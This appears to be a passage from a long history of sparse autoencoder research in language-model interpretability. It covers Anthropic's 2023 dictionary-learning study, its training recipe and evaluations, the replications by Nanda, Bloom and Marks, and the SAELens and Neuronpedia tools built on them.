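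To practise finding features in trained networks, the team started with handwritten-digit classifiers with 16 to 64 neurons per layer, which it expected to be easier than language models. The directions it found often looked interpretable, each matching a particular way of drawing a digit, but they could have been just clusters of similar images. To reconstruct the activations well, the team needed either about as many directions as images or many active directions per image. The work proved harder than expected, and the team moved on to language models.

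By May 2023 dictionary learning was Anthropic's leading candidate, but the team had not settled on an algorithm. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes experiments with a classical method that alternates between solving for the weights and updating the dictionary. The team wanted to find out how many features a dataset contains. A larger dictionary takes more information to write down, but it allows sparser weights, which take less. On synthetic data, the best trade-off between total information and reconstruction error came when the dictionary had as many directions as there were true features. The team called this turning point a "bounce". MMCS, the score Conjecture introduced, was also highest at that size.

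In the same update, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah wrote that their worries about classical methods were a reason to use Conjecture's kind of autoencoder, but that they had found autoencoders more fragile and sensitive to training settings. By October the team had chosen autoencoders anyway, because they scale easily to billions of examples and because classical methods might be too powerful. A language model cannot be solving an NP-hard problem exactly, so a strong solver might recover features that the model cannot use. An SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at picking features out of superposition.

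At Anthropic, Trenton Bricken wrote the first sparse autoencoder implementation and argued for the approach. He and Adly Templeton then did most of the work on the training method. Bricken and colleagues say that Sharkey, Braun and Millidge "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach", because Anthropic had been exploring it as only one of several approaches.

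Conjecture's report may well have influenced Anthropic's choice of method. Anthropic's comment on the report suggests that the company may have had the idea separately, but five months later it was still undecided about which method to use. By then it was using Conjecture's score and citing Conjecture's setup as the alternative to classical methods, and Sharkey had commented on its work.

### The model and its activations

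The model had one attention block, one MLP layer of 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. Anthropic trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, instead of its own internal data, to make the experiments easier to reproduce.

A model this small probably has fewer features than a large one, so a cheap dictionary might cover most of them. The team could also afford to train it for unusually long, which it hoped would produce cleaner representations. And with only one layer, each latent has a nearly linear effect on the model's output. For a latent with direction d, the effect on the scores (logits) of all possible next tokens is roughly

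logit weights = W_unembed · W_down · d

where W_down maps the MLP's activations back to the residual stream and W_unembed turns the residual stream into one logit per token. The full calculation also approximates a normalisation step between the two.

A one-layer model may be a favourable case for sparse autoencoders, because its linear structure makes linear features more likely. Bricken and colleagues cited results from Cunningham's group on deeper models as a reason to think their own results would generalise.

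The team ran the model on 40 million passages and kept the activations for 250 tokens from each, which gave 10 billion vectors. Training used just over 8 billion of these without repeats, in a million steps of 8,192 vectors each. This was at least 160 times as much data as Cunningham's group used in any run. The team found that more data made latents subjectively "sharper" and easier to interpret.

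Anthropic trained two transformers, A and B, that differed only in their random starting weights, then trained SAEs of many sizes on both. Most of the analysis concerns one SAE with 4,096 latents, trained on transformer A.

### The training recipe

The basic architecture and loss are the standard ones. Most of what was new was in the details.

Conjecture and Cunningham's group had used a bias only in the encoder. Anthropic's SAE also subtracts a learned bias from each input and adds it back to the output. The model's neurons pass through a ReLU, so their activations are never negative and their centre lies away from zero. Without the added bias, an SAE has to use latents to represent that centre on every token, which increases the L1 penalty. On toy data with an offset, Anthropic's SAEs failed to show the bounce until the team applied this bias at both the input and the output. Training starts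 with the bias at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. Hobbhahn, an outside researcher, had prompted the idea with posts showing that some toy models shift their data away from the ReLU's threshold.

Anthropic also learned the encoder and decoder weights separately, whereas Cunningham's group had used one matrix for both. This helps most when two latents have similar directions. For example, suppose the decoder directions are d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, 0.6). If the encoder uses the same vectors, an input of d₁ gives dot products of 1 and 0.8, so the second latent activates strongly although its feature is absent. If the encoder uses (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67), an input of d₁ gives 1 and 0, and an input of d₂ gives 0 and 1. The team saw a milder version of this in its trained SAEs, where latents with similar decoder directions had encoder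 rows that tilted away from each other.

Like earlier SAEs, Anthropic's keeps each decoder column at length 1. At first, the team simply rescaled every column after each training step. But Adam, the training algorithm, sets its step sizes using running averages of past gradients, and those averages included changes in length that the rescaling then undid. The solution was to remove the part of the gradient that points along the column before taking the step:

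g′ = g − (g · d)d

For a column d = (1, 0) and a gradient g = (3, 1), removing the part of the gradient parallel to the column leaves (0, 1), which turns the column without lengthening it. Removing the parallel part lowered the loss by a small but real amount.

Cunningham's group had only planned to try restarting dead latents. Anthropic had a working procedure, which it called neuron resampling:

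1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find every latent that has not activated in the previous 12,500 steps (about 100 million vectors).
2. Compute the SAE's loss on a random sample of 819,200 activation vectors.
3. Give each vector a probability of selection proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead latent, draw a vector using these probabilities, scale it to length 1, and make it the latent's decoder direction.
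5. Use the same vector for the latent's encoder row, scaled to a fifth of the average length of the live latents' rows. Set the latent's encoder bias to zero.
6. Reset Adam's running averages for every weight and bias that has changed.

Squaring the loss steers dead latents towards the inputs that the SAE reconstructs worst. A vector with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to be selected. Because its encoder row is short, a revived latent at first activates only weakly, and only on inputs like the one it copied, so it doesn't disrupt the rest of the dictionary. Even so, resampling caused sudden spikes in the loss, and training failed if the team resampled too often. In January 2024 Anthropic replaced resampling with a different method.

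The team also found that lower learning rates gave better results if training ran long enough. But it made these changes at different times and did not test each one in a controlled experiment. It bases its reasons for them on intuition and informal evidence.

Groups copying the recipe also need to check how the loss is scaled before reusing a penalty coefficient. Anthropic averaged the squared error over the 512 entries of each vector but summed the L1 penalty over latents, so a coefficient of 0.004 is equivalent to about 2 when both terms are summed. Cunningham's group had traced a puzzle in Conjecture's plots to a similar difference in scaling.

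### Four latents tested in detail

The strongest evidence that latents can be monosemantic comes from four latents that respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew, and base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary letters and digits. For each latent, Bricken and colleagues asked whether it activates only in the right context, activates whenever that context occurs, has a sensible effect on the output, is more than a copy of a single neuron, and has a similar counterpart in the other transformer.

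To answer the first two on millions of tokens, they needed an automatic test for each context. For a string s they computed

log [P(s | context) / P(s)]

which is high when the string is much more likely in that context than in general text. For base64, for example, they treated text as a random sequence of the 64 permitted characters, each with probability 1/64.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent is active. The share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. The latent is inactive on some Arabic text, including several cases of the prefix "al-", but another Arabic latent activates in exactly those places.

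No neuron responds to Arabic the way the latent does. Only one neuron had any Arabic among the 20 examples that activated it most, and it had just one such example. The neuron whose activity best matched the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The latent's direction is spread over many neurons, 27 of which have weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude, and the three largest weights by magnitude are all negative.

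The tests of the output matter because the SAE never sees the output during training. A latent that merely reflected a pattern in the text would not be expected to affect the model's predictions in a matching way. The Arabic latent's logit weights favour Arabic characters. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic script, and the only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks shared with other scripts. When the researchers fixed latents at high values and let the model write, the text matched their interpretations of those latents.

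| Latent | Correlation with the automatic test | Correlation with the best match in transformer B |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The researchers attribute the low figure for base64 mostly to the test. Strings of hexadecimal digits also pass it, but a separate latent responds to those. The closest neuron has a correlation of only 0.18 with the base64 latent, and also responds to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses.

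The researchers picked these four because their contexts are easy to define. An automatic test for text about fantasy games, another feature they found, would be much harder to write.

### Ratings of typical latents

To find out how interpretable an ordinary latent is, Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, rated a random set of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. For each, the team divided the range of activations into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from all of them, not only the strongest. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons, using a rubric worth up to 14 points that covered his confidence in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted the activations and the effect on the output.

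The median interval for a latent scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not even suggest an explanation. The difference is very large, but all the scores came from a single rater, who was also an author. Explanations also fitted strong activations better than weak ones, which could mean that some latents point slightly away from the features they should represent.

The team then adapted OpenAI's automated scoring, using Claude 2 instead of GPT-4 and testing each latent or neuron on 60 examples of nine tokens each. These included weak and medium activations, which OpenAI's method had mostly left out. Latents scored well above neurons. In a further test, Claude read an explanation of a latent or neuron and judged whether it makes a given token more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

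Unlike Cunningham's group, Anthropic also scored an SAE trained on a randomised version of its transformer, made by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix. In the automated activation test, the latents from the shuffled model had a higher median score than those from the trained one. Many of the shuffled model's latents responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", which made them trivial to explain. Among latents that responded to more than one token, those from the trained model scored higher. Jermyn's ratings also favoured the trained model, and the shuffled model did no better than chance in the test on output tokens.

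This result appeared in an appendix, fifteen months before Heap and colleagues published a paper on the same problem. The ratings and the output tests are therefore better evidence than the automated activation scores, because they cover what a latent does as well as what it responds to.

### How much of the layer the latents capture

A dictionary could contain many clear latents and still miss most of what the layer does. To measure this, the team replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and calculated

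share recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss without MLP − normal loss)

Suppose the model's normal loss is 3.0 and rises to 4.0 when the MLP's output is set to zero. If the loss with the SAE is 3.21, the SAE has recovered 79% of the difference. The 4,096-latent SAE recovered this percentage. The best result quoted, 94.5%, came from an SAE with 131,072 latents and a weak penalty.

These percentages probably overstate the autoencoder's success. Removing an entire layer does so much damage that almost any partial replacement looks good by comparison. In informal experiments, the team reached similar percentages by training a transformer with a small MLP from scratch. The measure also counts every latent that helps the reconstruction, whether or not anyone can interpret it.

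### Do two models have the same features?

Anthropic next compared the 4,096-latent SAE with its counterpart trained on transformer B. For each latent from A, it found the latent from B whose activations were most correlated with it over about 41 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when the same method was applied to the two transformers' neurons.

Two latents that respond to the same text can still have different effects, so the team also compared logit weights. These agreed much less than activations did. For the two Arabic latents, the correlation was 0.91 for activations but 0.23 for logit weights. The latents in the most extreme pair both respond to an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated. Both latents strongly favour the full stop that comes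 next, and their effects on all other tokens look like noise. When the team weighted each latent's effects by the tokens that actually followed, latents with similar activations usually had similar effects.

The comparison shows that the latents do not depend on one random starting point. It is weaker evidence that they are "true" features of language models in general, because both transformers had the same architecture and training text. Some latents did resemble features from other work, including the German and title-case detectors that Logan Riggs had found in a six-layer model.

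### Feature splitting

Latents often came in groups with related meanings, and the groups grew as the dictionary did. The team called this feature splitting. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one responded to base64. With 4,096 latents, three did, and with 16,384, many more did.

Two of the three were easy to explain. One mostly responds to letters and the other to digits. The digit latent is much less likely to predict another digit because two adjacent digits normally form one token, so a single-digit token is rarely followed by another digit.

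The third feature seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. It activates on base64 that encodes readable text. Nobody had expected a one-layer model to make this distinction, and a search for features chosen in advance would have missed it.

Splitting does not always follow a neat tree, because latents in a small dictionary can both split and merge to form those in a larger one. The team's explanation is that a model has many similar features packed closely together, and a small dictionary covers each cluster with a few broad latents. On this view, a larger dictionary describes the same features in more detail, so choosing exactly the right number of latents matters less than Conjecture had thought. This view also offers another explanation for disagreement between dictionaries of different sizes, which Conjecture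 had treated as a sign that at least one was wrong.

But the training method could produce some of the splitting by itself. One dictionary had over a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as "the" in physics. Suppose the model has two features, one for "the" and one for physics, with perpendicular directions and a strength of 1 each. Two latents would represent them with an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single latent for "the in physics", pointing along their sum, would give the same reconstruction with a penalty of √2 λ, or about 1.41λ. An SAE with spare latents can therefore lower its loss by learning a latent for the combination.

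Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that their sparsity penalty might favour combined features, such as one for "the" in physics text, but thought many of these were real features of the model. If a model only added the separate effects of "the" and of physics, it would make nouns in general and physics vocabulary in general more likely. A dedicated feature could make the particular nouns that follow "the" in physics text more likely, so learning one could improve the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues could not determine from their experiments how many of the hundred latents for "the" came from the model and how many from the penalty.

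### What the team could not settle

The study's biggest gap was that it had no satisfactory measure of success. A bounce in total information had identified the right number of features on synthetic data, but total information was a poor guide on the transformer. SAEs with hundreds of active latents per token could score better than much sparser ones, and the scores were only weakly related to how interpretable the latents looked. The team instead used reconstruction error, toy problems, manual inspection, and the density of each latent, which is the fraction of tokens on which it activates.

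The latents in one SAE formed two groups by density, one active on about one token in 100,000 and the other on about one in 10 million. Almost all the latents in the denser group were interpretable, but almost none in the other group were. The team called the less dense group the ultralow-density cluster and considered it an artefact of training, but did not know the cause. More of these latents died with longer training, and the two groups overlapped when dictionaries were large and penalties were strong. The team suspected that the cluster might partly explain why Robert Huben had found two groups of similarity scores when he compared dictionaries. In the main SAE, 292 latents were in the cluster and another 168 were dead. Anthropic left out these 460 latents, about 11% of the dictionary, when it rated typical latents.

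Even the largest SAEs had not found every feature in a layer of only 512 neurons, since bigger dictionaries kept revealing rarer ones. This made it hard to predict how much compute scaling would require. For an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, an SAE with 100 times as many latents would need about 20 billion weights. Learning rare features might also require a large part of the subject model's training data. The team thought that training the SAE could take more compute than training the model.

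Conjecture had taken a similar worry as a reason to build models without superposition. Anthropic instead saw it as a difficult engineering problem of the kind that large AI companies are good at. In January 2024 it reported interpretable latents from an eight-layer model, with more abstract ones in the middle layers. It also reported preliminary results from models with billions of parameters. Some latents in the largest models responded to the same concept in several languages.

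### What Anthropic gave its readers

Along with the paper, Anthropic published an online browser for the latents of 90 dictionaries. For each latent, readers could see examples from across its range of activations, the tokens it made more or less likely, and how removing it changed the model's predictions. They could also sort the latents at random to check whether the paper's examples were typical. A separate view showed all the latents active on each token of 25 texts.

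Bricken and colleagues wrote an appendix of practical advice on training SAEs. It gave the full resampling procedure, the batch size and the number of steps, with the reasons for each choice. They did not mention releasing Anthropic's code or the weights of its transformers and SAEs. Readers could instead download code and trained SAEs from Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose replication appeared with the paper.

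## The first replications and the public tools built on them

Neel Nanda's replication appeared alongside Anthropic's paper, so he had probably seen the work before its release. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), the long version of his public comment, he also mentions advice on training from Anthropic's researchers. He released two trained SAEs, a tutorial notebook for loading them and interpreting a latent, and training code he described as very rough.

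Anthropic and Cunningham's group had already replicated each other's work by accident. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a member of Cunningham's group calls the two projects "a form of replication" because both followed Conjecture's report, though he did not know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. Nanda's replication was deliberate, and anyone could download the result.

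### Nanda's one-layer model

Nanda used a public model, gelu-1l, which he loaded through TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying the internals of transformers. The model has one layer, 2,048 MLP neurons and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. It was trained on 22 billion tokens, 80% web text and 20% Python code. Its neurons use GELU, a smoothed version of the ReLU in Anthropic's model.

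Each SAE had 16,384 latents and an expansion factor of 8, the same factor Anthropic had used for most of its analysis. Training on 2 billion tokens took about 12 hours on one workstation graphics card. The first few attempts failed because the L1 penalty was too strong and almost every latent died.

Anthropic's researchers had told Nanda to avoid filling a training batch with tokens from the same passage. He did not have the disk space to store and shuffle all 2 billion activation vectors, so he kept a buffer of activations from 1.5 million passages, shuffled it, and refilled it whenever half was used up. Other researchers later copied this method.

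Replacing the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction recovered 92% of the increase in loss caused by setting those activations to zero. Nanda also tried replacing every activation vector with the average one, which recovered 25%. Measured from that stricter baseline, the SAE recovered (92 − 25)/(100 − 25), or about 89%.

Of the first eight latents that activated reasonably often, six seemed interpretable. One activated on headlines and title case, and another activated on phrases like "and I" and made "'ll" more likely to come next. This was a quick check with no comparison to neurons, so it is much weaker evidence than Anthropic's blind ratings. Still, it showed that someone outside the company could make the method work on a different model with a different activation function.

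### How many neurons a latent uses

Anthropic had shown that its Arabic latent was spread over many neurons. Nanda measured this spread for every latent in the dictionary except those that almost never activated. He squared the weights in each decoder column and calculated what share of the total came from the largest weight and what share came from the next nine. For example, if a column of length 1 has a weight of 0.7 on one neuron, that neuron accounts for 49% of the total.

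He counted a latent as relying on a single neuron if the top neuron's share was above 35% and the next nine added less than 10%. About 4% of latents met this test, and another 4% relied on a small group of neurons. For the remaining 92%, the top ten neurons together accounted for less than 35%.

Nanda had expected the opposite, since an SAE could easily learn one latent for each neuron or small cluster of neurons. He could explain how a single neuron detects a feature, by adding up evidence until it crosses a threshold, but he had no similar explanation for features spread over hundreds of neurons. The directions differed from random ones in having weights with higher kurtosis, meaning that a few weights were unusually large. Nanda could not rule out that the true features use fewer neurons and that the SAE had added noise to them.

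### The latents that almost never activate

In Anthropic's main SAE, 7% of latents belonged to the ultralow-density cluster and another 4% were dead. Nanda found no dead latents, but about 60% of his activated on fewer than one token in 10,000. He suspected this was because he had reset rare latents to random weights, a simpler method than pointing them at badly reconstructed inputs. Removing the rare latents reduced the share of loss recovered only from 92% to 91%.

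Nanda then compared the encoder rows of the rare latents and found that nearly all of them pointed the same way, with 97.5% having a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average. On one input, 95% of the rare latents activated at once. Their decoder directions had no such pattern. A second SAE, trained from a different random start, found almost the same encoder direction, so the direction was not an accident of one training run. Nanda could not work out what it represented. When he forced a new SAE to avoid it, another cluster formed around a different direction.

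A reader suggested that these latents were on their way to dying. A latent's weights change only when it activates, so the rarer it becomes, the more slowly it dies. Meanwhile, the L1 penalty pushes a useless latent to activate as little as possible. For an encoder row w of a given length, that means minimising the average of

ReLU(w·x + b)

over the data. The best w puts almost all the activation vectors on the side where the ReLU returns zero. Every useless latent faces the same problem, so they should all arrive at a similar answer, or at the next best one if the first is forbidden. Nothing pushes their decoder directions together.

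Nanda found this persuasive, but one detail did not fit. The rare latents in Anthropic's SAE had large negative biases, as dying latents should, while Nanda's did not. In a note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan credited Nanda with finding the shared direction. They wrote that the cluster had taken up most of the capacity of Anthropic's widest SAEs and was an obstacle to scaling.

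### Encoder, decoder and wasted dimensions

Nanda agreed with Anthropic that the encoder and decoder need separate weights. Among latents that activated reasonably often, he found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between a latent's encoder row and its decoder column. Tied weights would have forced this similarity to be 1.

Latents with a value this low can still reconstruct well. In the earlier example of two overlapping features, each encoder row had a cosine of only 0.6 with its own decoder column, but the encoder still recovered both features perfectly. The rows were longer than 1, which made up for the angle.

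Nanda also noticed that an SAE on MLP activations wastes much of its capacity. The 2,048 neurons feed into a residual stream of 512 dimensions, so three quarters of the dimensions in the MLP's activations have no effect on anything later in the model, but the SAE still has to reconstruct them. Anthropic's model, with 512 neurons and 128 dimensions, had the same ratio. Nanda recommended training on the MLP's output instead, which would make the SAE four times smaller. When he did this on a two-layer model, he got truly dead latents but few ultra-rare ones, although he had also changed the model.

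His own code had a bug. He removed the part of each gradient that points along the decoder column, as Anthropic had, but did not then rescale the column to length 1. A step at right angles to a column makes it slightly longer, so the lengths drift over many steps. For example, moving (1, 0) by (0, 0.1) gives a column of length 1.005. He warned that this might have affected his other results.

At least one other researcher reused the code to train SAEs for GPT-2 small on a billion tokens. The SAEs are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as *gpt2 small sparse autoencoders*.

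### Bloom's autoencoders for GPT-2

On 2 February 2024 Joseph Bloom, a former computational biologist, published *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, with weights, code and a tutorial. It was the first release to cover every layer of the model's residual stream in one set with detailed quality figures. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and interpretability researchers had already studied it heavily. Bloom did the work in the winter 2023–24 cohort of MATS, the training programme that Cunningham had also listed, with Nanda and Arthur Conmy as mentors. Funding came from Lightspeed Grants and from donors and a regranting programme on the funding platform Manifund.

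Bloom named the source of most parts of his recipe:

- Separate encoder and decoder weights, and an output bias that starts at the geometric median of the data, came from Anthropic's paper.
- Ghost gradients, a way of reviving dead latents, came from Anthropic's January 2024 update, which Bloom had learned of only a week earlier.
- The shuffled buffer of activations came from Nanda.
- A gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training, which kept more latents alive, came from Conmy.
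- The pages for inspecting latents came from Callum McDougall, who had reproduced Anthropic's latent browser.

Anthropic had recommended the geometric median from the start, but Bloom's team did not try it until months later. Bloom thought it obvious in hindsight, and said the team had been considering many other improvements at the time.

| | Anthropic's main SAE | Nanda | Bloom |
|---|---|---|---|
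| Activations | 512 MLP neurons | 2,048 MLP neurons | Residual stream, 768 dimensions |
| Latents | 4,096 | 16,384 | 24,576 per layer |
| Expansion factor | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| Training vectors | 8 billion | 2 billion | 300 million |
| Remedy for dead latents | Resampling towards badly reconstructed inputs | Random reset | Ghost gradients |

The new runs took three hours, whereas a run with about 50,000 latents and a billion tokens had taken Bloom 20 hours a week before the release. He attributed much of the speedup to ghost gradients, because they seemed to keep latents alive without the long recovery that follows each resampling. Somebody found an error in his implementation the day after he published.

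Ghost gradients replace a dead latent's activation with the exponential of its input to the ReLU, so that the latent can learn even when the ReLU returns zero. Bloom's code applied the ReLU before the exponential, so a dead latent's negative input became 0 and then 1, whatever the text. The encoder therefore received no information about which inputs the latent should respond to. After further experiments, Bloom concluded that he had fewer dead latents mostly because he had halved the dictionary size. A correct implementation reduced the number of dead latents further.

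The SAEs themselves were still usable. Bloom reported these figures, of which the last column is GPT-2's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations at one point in the model (the normal loss is 3.3):

| Layer | Variance explained | L0 | Latents alive | Loss with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 12 | 80% | 3.32 |
| 3 | 97.0% | 26 | 86% | 3.48 |
| 6 | 93.9% | 50 | 100% | 3.44 |
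| 9 | 92.1% | 71 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 11 | 93.3% | 59 | 100% | 3.57 |

A reader objected that a 0.3 increase in loss is large, roughly the difference between Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The worst layer raises GPT-2's perplexity from about 27 to about 36. Another commenter thought the comparison with Pythia was probably about right, but noted that the two sets of losses were not directly comparable because they came from different text and tokenisers. Bloom welcomed the comparison and agreed to describe his results as good only relative to his earlier ones.

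Researchers in the comments disagreed about how much this matters. Some argued that many uses, such as monitoring a model or explaining its behaviour on a narrow task, do not require an SAE to preserve performance on all text. Others replied that almost any set of directions will reconstruct the activations well if the inputs are narrow enough, and one direction is enough for a single token. An SAE that works only on narrow tasks might therefore give explanations that fail on new inputs. The disagreement depends partly on whether language models run on a few general algorithms or many separate rules of thumb, and neither side had evidence to settle that.

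### What a second group could do with the weights

With released weights, a researcher can run any text through GPT-2, see which latents activate, remove some of them and measure the effect, without training anything. Researchers can also check the original numbers. Samuel Marks, who had released his own SAEs and code in December 2023, ran his own evaluation on Bloom's SAEs for layers 1 and 7. His sparsity figures agreed with Bloom's, but he measured a far worse prediction loss with the SAE in place.

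Bloom and Marks discussed several possible causes, including padding, the choice of text, the handling of the bias and the point at which they read the activations. Bloom had forgotten to subtract the mean when he calculated variance explained, but correcting this barely changed the result. Logan Riggs, of Cunningham's group, found the cause. Bloom had trained and tested on passages of 128 tokens, while Marks had tested on passages of any length, and the reconstructions became much worse beyond 128 tokens. When Marks limited his test to 128 tokens, he got Bloom's results.

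Marks's own SAEs for Pythia-70M did not have this problem. One possible reason is that GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in a text, whereas Pythia encodes position in a way that extends better to longer passages. Another is that Marks trained on passages of varying length. Bloom's figures were correct for the conditions he tested, but people who used his SAEs on ordinary long documents would have got poor results without knowing why. The problem was discovered because the weights and evaluation code were public.

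Nineteen other posts on the same forum link to Bloom's release, all but one of them from 2024. Their subjects range from reconstruction errors to whether SAEs transfer to fine-tuned models, though a link does not prove that the writer used the weights.

### The role of MATS

Bloom's two mentors at MATS already had working recipes for training sparse autoencoders, and one of them, Nanda, had learned part of his from Anthropic's researchers. They had told Nanda to mix passages, so he built a shuffled buffer to do it, and Bloom adopted the buffer.

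Others in Bloom's cohort also published SAEs. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* describes SAEs trained on the outputs of the model's attention layers, which move information between tokens. The team had first tried this on a two-layer transformer, and reported that moving to GPT-2 took little further adjustment. Their SAEs often recovered more than 80% of the loss relative to zeroing the outputs. They too released their weights, while the work was still in progress, so that other groups could use them.

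Replications suit a programme like MATS. Participants have a few months and a small budget, and Bloom estimated that even his slower 20-hour run cost about $10 in computing. They can check their results against the published paper, and the finished SAEs are useful to other people even if they contain no new idea. But MATS was one of several routes by which SAEs spread, since Nanda's own replication and OpenAI's interest in the method did not depend on it.

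### From Bloom's code to SAELens

Bloom described his codebase at the time of the release as "pretty crazy". His public log of the training runs, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, still had the project name "mats_sae_training". About two months later the code became SAELens, a library that users can install with one command. Bloom and David Chanin maintained it, and the SAELens documentation also credits Curt Tigges and Anthony Duong.

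SAELens trains SAEs, loads released ones and analyses their latents. A user gives the release name and the layer, and SAELens downloads the weights and the settings needed to run them. This removes a common source of mistakes. When Bloom first tried to load one of Marks's SAEs into his own code, he got very bad results. He blamed a difference in how the two programs handled the decoder bias, but later withdrew that explanation. Marks's code can now load SAEs through SAELens.

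Use of SAELens grew quickly from a small base. On 1 June 2024, Ecosyste.ms' *sae-lens*, a page in an index of software packages, listed 2,577 downloads in the previous month and 53 GitHub stars, which users give to projects to bookmark them. By mid-December, Snyk's *sae-lens* listed 484 stars and 50 contributors. SourcePulse's *SAELens* listed 1,220 stars in February 2026, and depscope's *sae-lens* listed 18,241 weekly downloads around the same time or later that year. That is about 30 times the weekly rate of spring 2024, but an unknown share of downloads is automated, and the two services may count downloads differently.

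Bloom's code also spread by copying. The PyPI package *saev*, which trains SAEs on image models, started from a copy that another researcher, Hugo Fry, had adapted.

### Neuronpedia

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023, before Anthropic published its paper. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) describes the original site as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, based on the data and code that OpenAI had released with its automated explanations. William Saunders advised Lin informally. Lin turned the site into a game in which players explained neurons and a language model scored their explanations. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

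Soon after Bloom released his SAEs, Lin uploaded roughly the first 3,000 latents from each layer to Neuronpedia and told Bloom in a comment. Bloom then helped him drop the game and rebuild the site for SAE researchers. They announced the new version on 25 March 2024 in *Announcing Neuronpedia* (2024). Manifund's donors were the project's first supporters, and the Long-Term Future Fund was now paying for a year of work. Lin worked on the project full time, while Bloom, still at MATS, advised on its direction.

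The new site had pages for more than 600,000 latents, from Bloom's SAEs and from the attention SAEs by Connor Kissane and Robert Krzyzanowski. Each page used McDougall's version of Anthropic's display to show text that activated the latent. Pages for Bloom's latents also had explanations written by GPT-3.5, which Lin and Bloom admitted were often not very good. Users could test an explanation by typing in their own text and seeing whether the latent responded as expected. This is useful because the examples that activate a latent most strongly can make its meaning seem narrower than it is.

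The site let users compare SAEs from different groups on the same model. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists Bloom's release from February 2024, the attention SAEs from March, a set from Apollo Research from May, and OpenAI's from June. In July 2024 Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of SAEs for two of its open models. Neuronpedia, which one engineer had started as a hobbyist reference for neurons, hosted a demonstration.

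### The tools in 2025 and 2026

Lin made Neuronpedia's code public on 31 March 2025, along with more than four terabytes of data on 11 models. SAELens and Neuronpedia now both belong to the organisation Decode Research. Version 6 of SAELens, released in July 2025, changed how it trains and loads SAEs. By January 2026, the library supported several later designs as well as the one Bloom had started from, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026). In July 2026, Neuronpedia reported a surge in volunteer contributions to its code.

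Neuronpedia's home page in autumn 2026 lists SAEs for models from Google, Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI, and lets users search 50 million latents and other directions. Anthropic helps fund Neuronpedia and publishes some of its own research tools there. The site's newest tools include many that are not SAEs, such as programs that trace a model's intermediate steps, a browser for attention heads, and a method that translates activations directly into English.

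## University groups and sparse feature circuits

Samuel Marks, whose test showed that Bloom's SAEs failed on long passages, had trained his own with Aaron Mueller, a colleague at Northeastern University. They wanted to use latents to explain how a language model arrives at a particular output, but had no suitable SAEs. They released their SAEs and code in December 2023, in *Some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning*.

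In March 2024, Marks, Rager and colleagues published *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which describes how to find a small set of latents, and the causal links between them, that accounts for one behaviour of a model. Marks, Mueller and David Bau worked at Northeastern, Eric Michaud at MIT and Yonatan Belinkov at the Technion in Israel, while Can Rager was independent. Anthropic's October 2023 study contains no such circuits because its SAEs covered only one place in a one-layer model, where no latent can act on another.

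### The dictionary_learning code

Marks and Mueller's code, called dictionary_learning, follows Anthropic's paper closely, including the resampling scheme, which Marks called "wacky". It takes the shuffled buffer of activations from Nanda's replication. Marks and Mueller also raised the learning rate gradually at the start of training, because the training algorithm was killing many latents in its first few steps. They trained on the output of each MLP layer instead of its neurons, as Nanda had recommended. The code runs on nnsight, a library from Bau's lab for reading and changing a model's activations.

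The release covered Pythia-70M, with one set of 8,192 latents per layer and another of 32,768. Marks rated them "decent, but not amazing". Only 12% to 23% of the larger set's latents were alive, but they seemed easier to interpret than the smaller set's. The smaller set reconstructed the activations better, though Marks suspected that latents active on many tokens were improving its figures without meaning anything. In layer 3, removing the 2,041 most frequent latents cut L0 from 175 to just under 40, but the share of loss recovered fell only from 90% to 78%.

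For the circuits paper, the group trained new SAEs on the embeddings and on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of all six layers. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on about 2 billion tokens. Logan Riggs, of Cunningham's group, helped with the training, so the university project drew on direct help from the earlier independent project as well as on its published paper.

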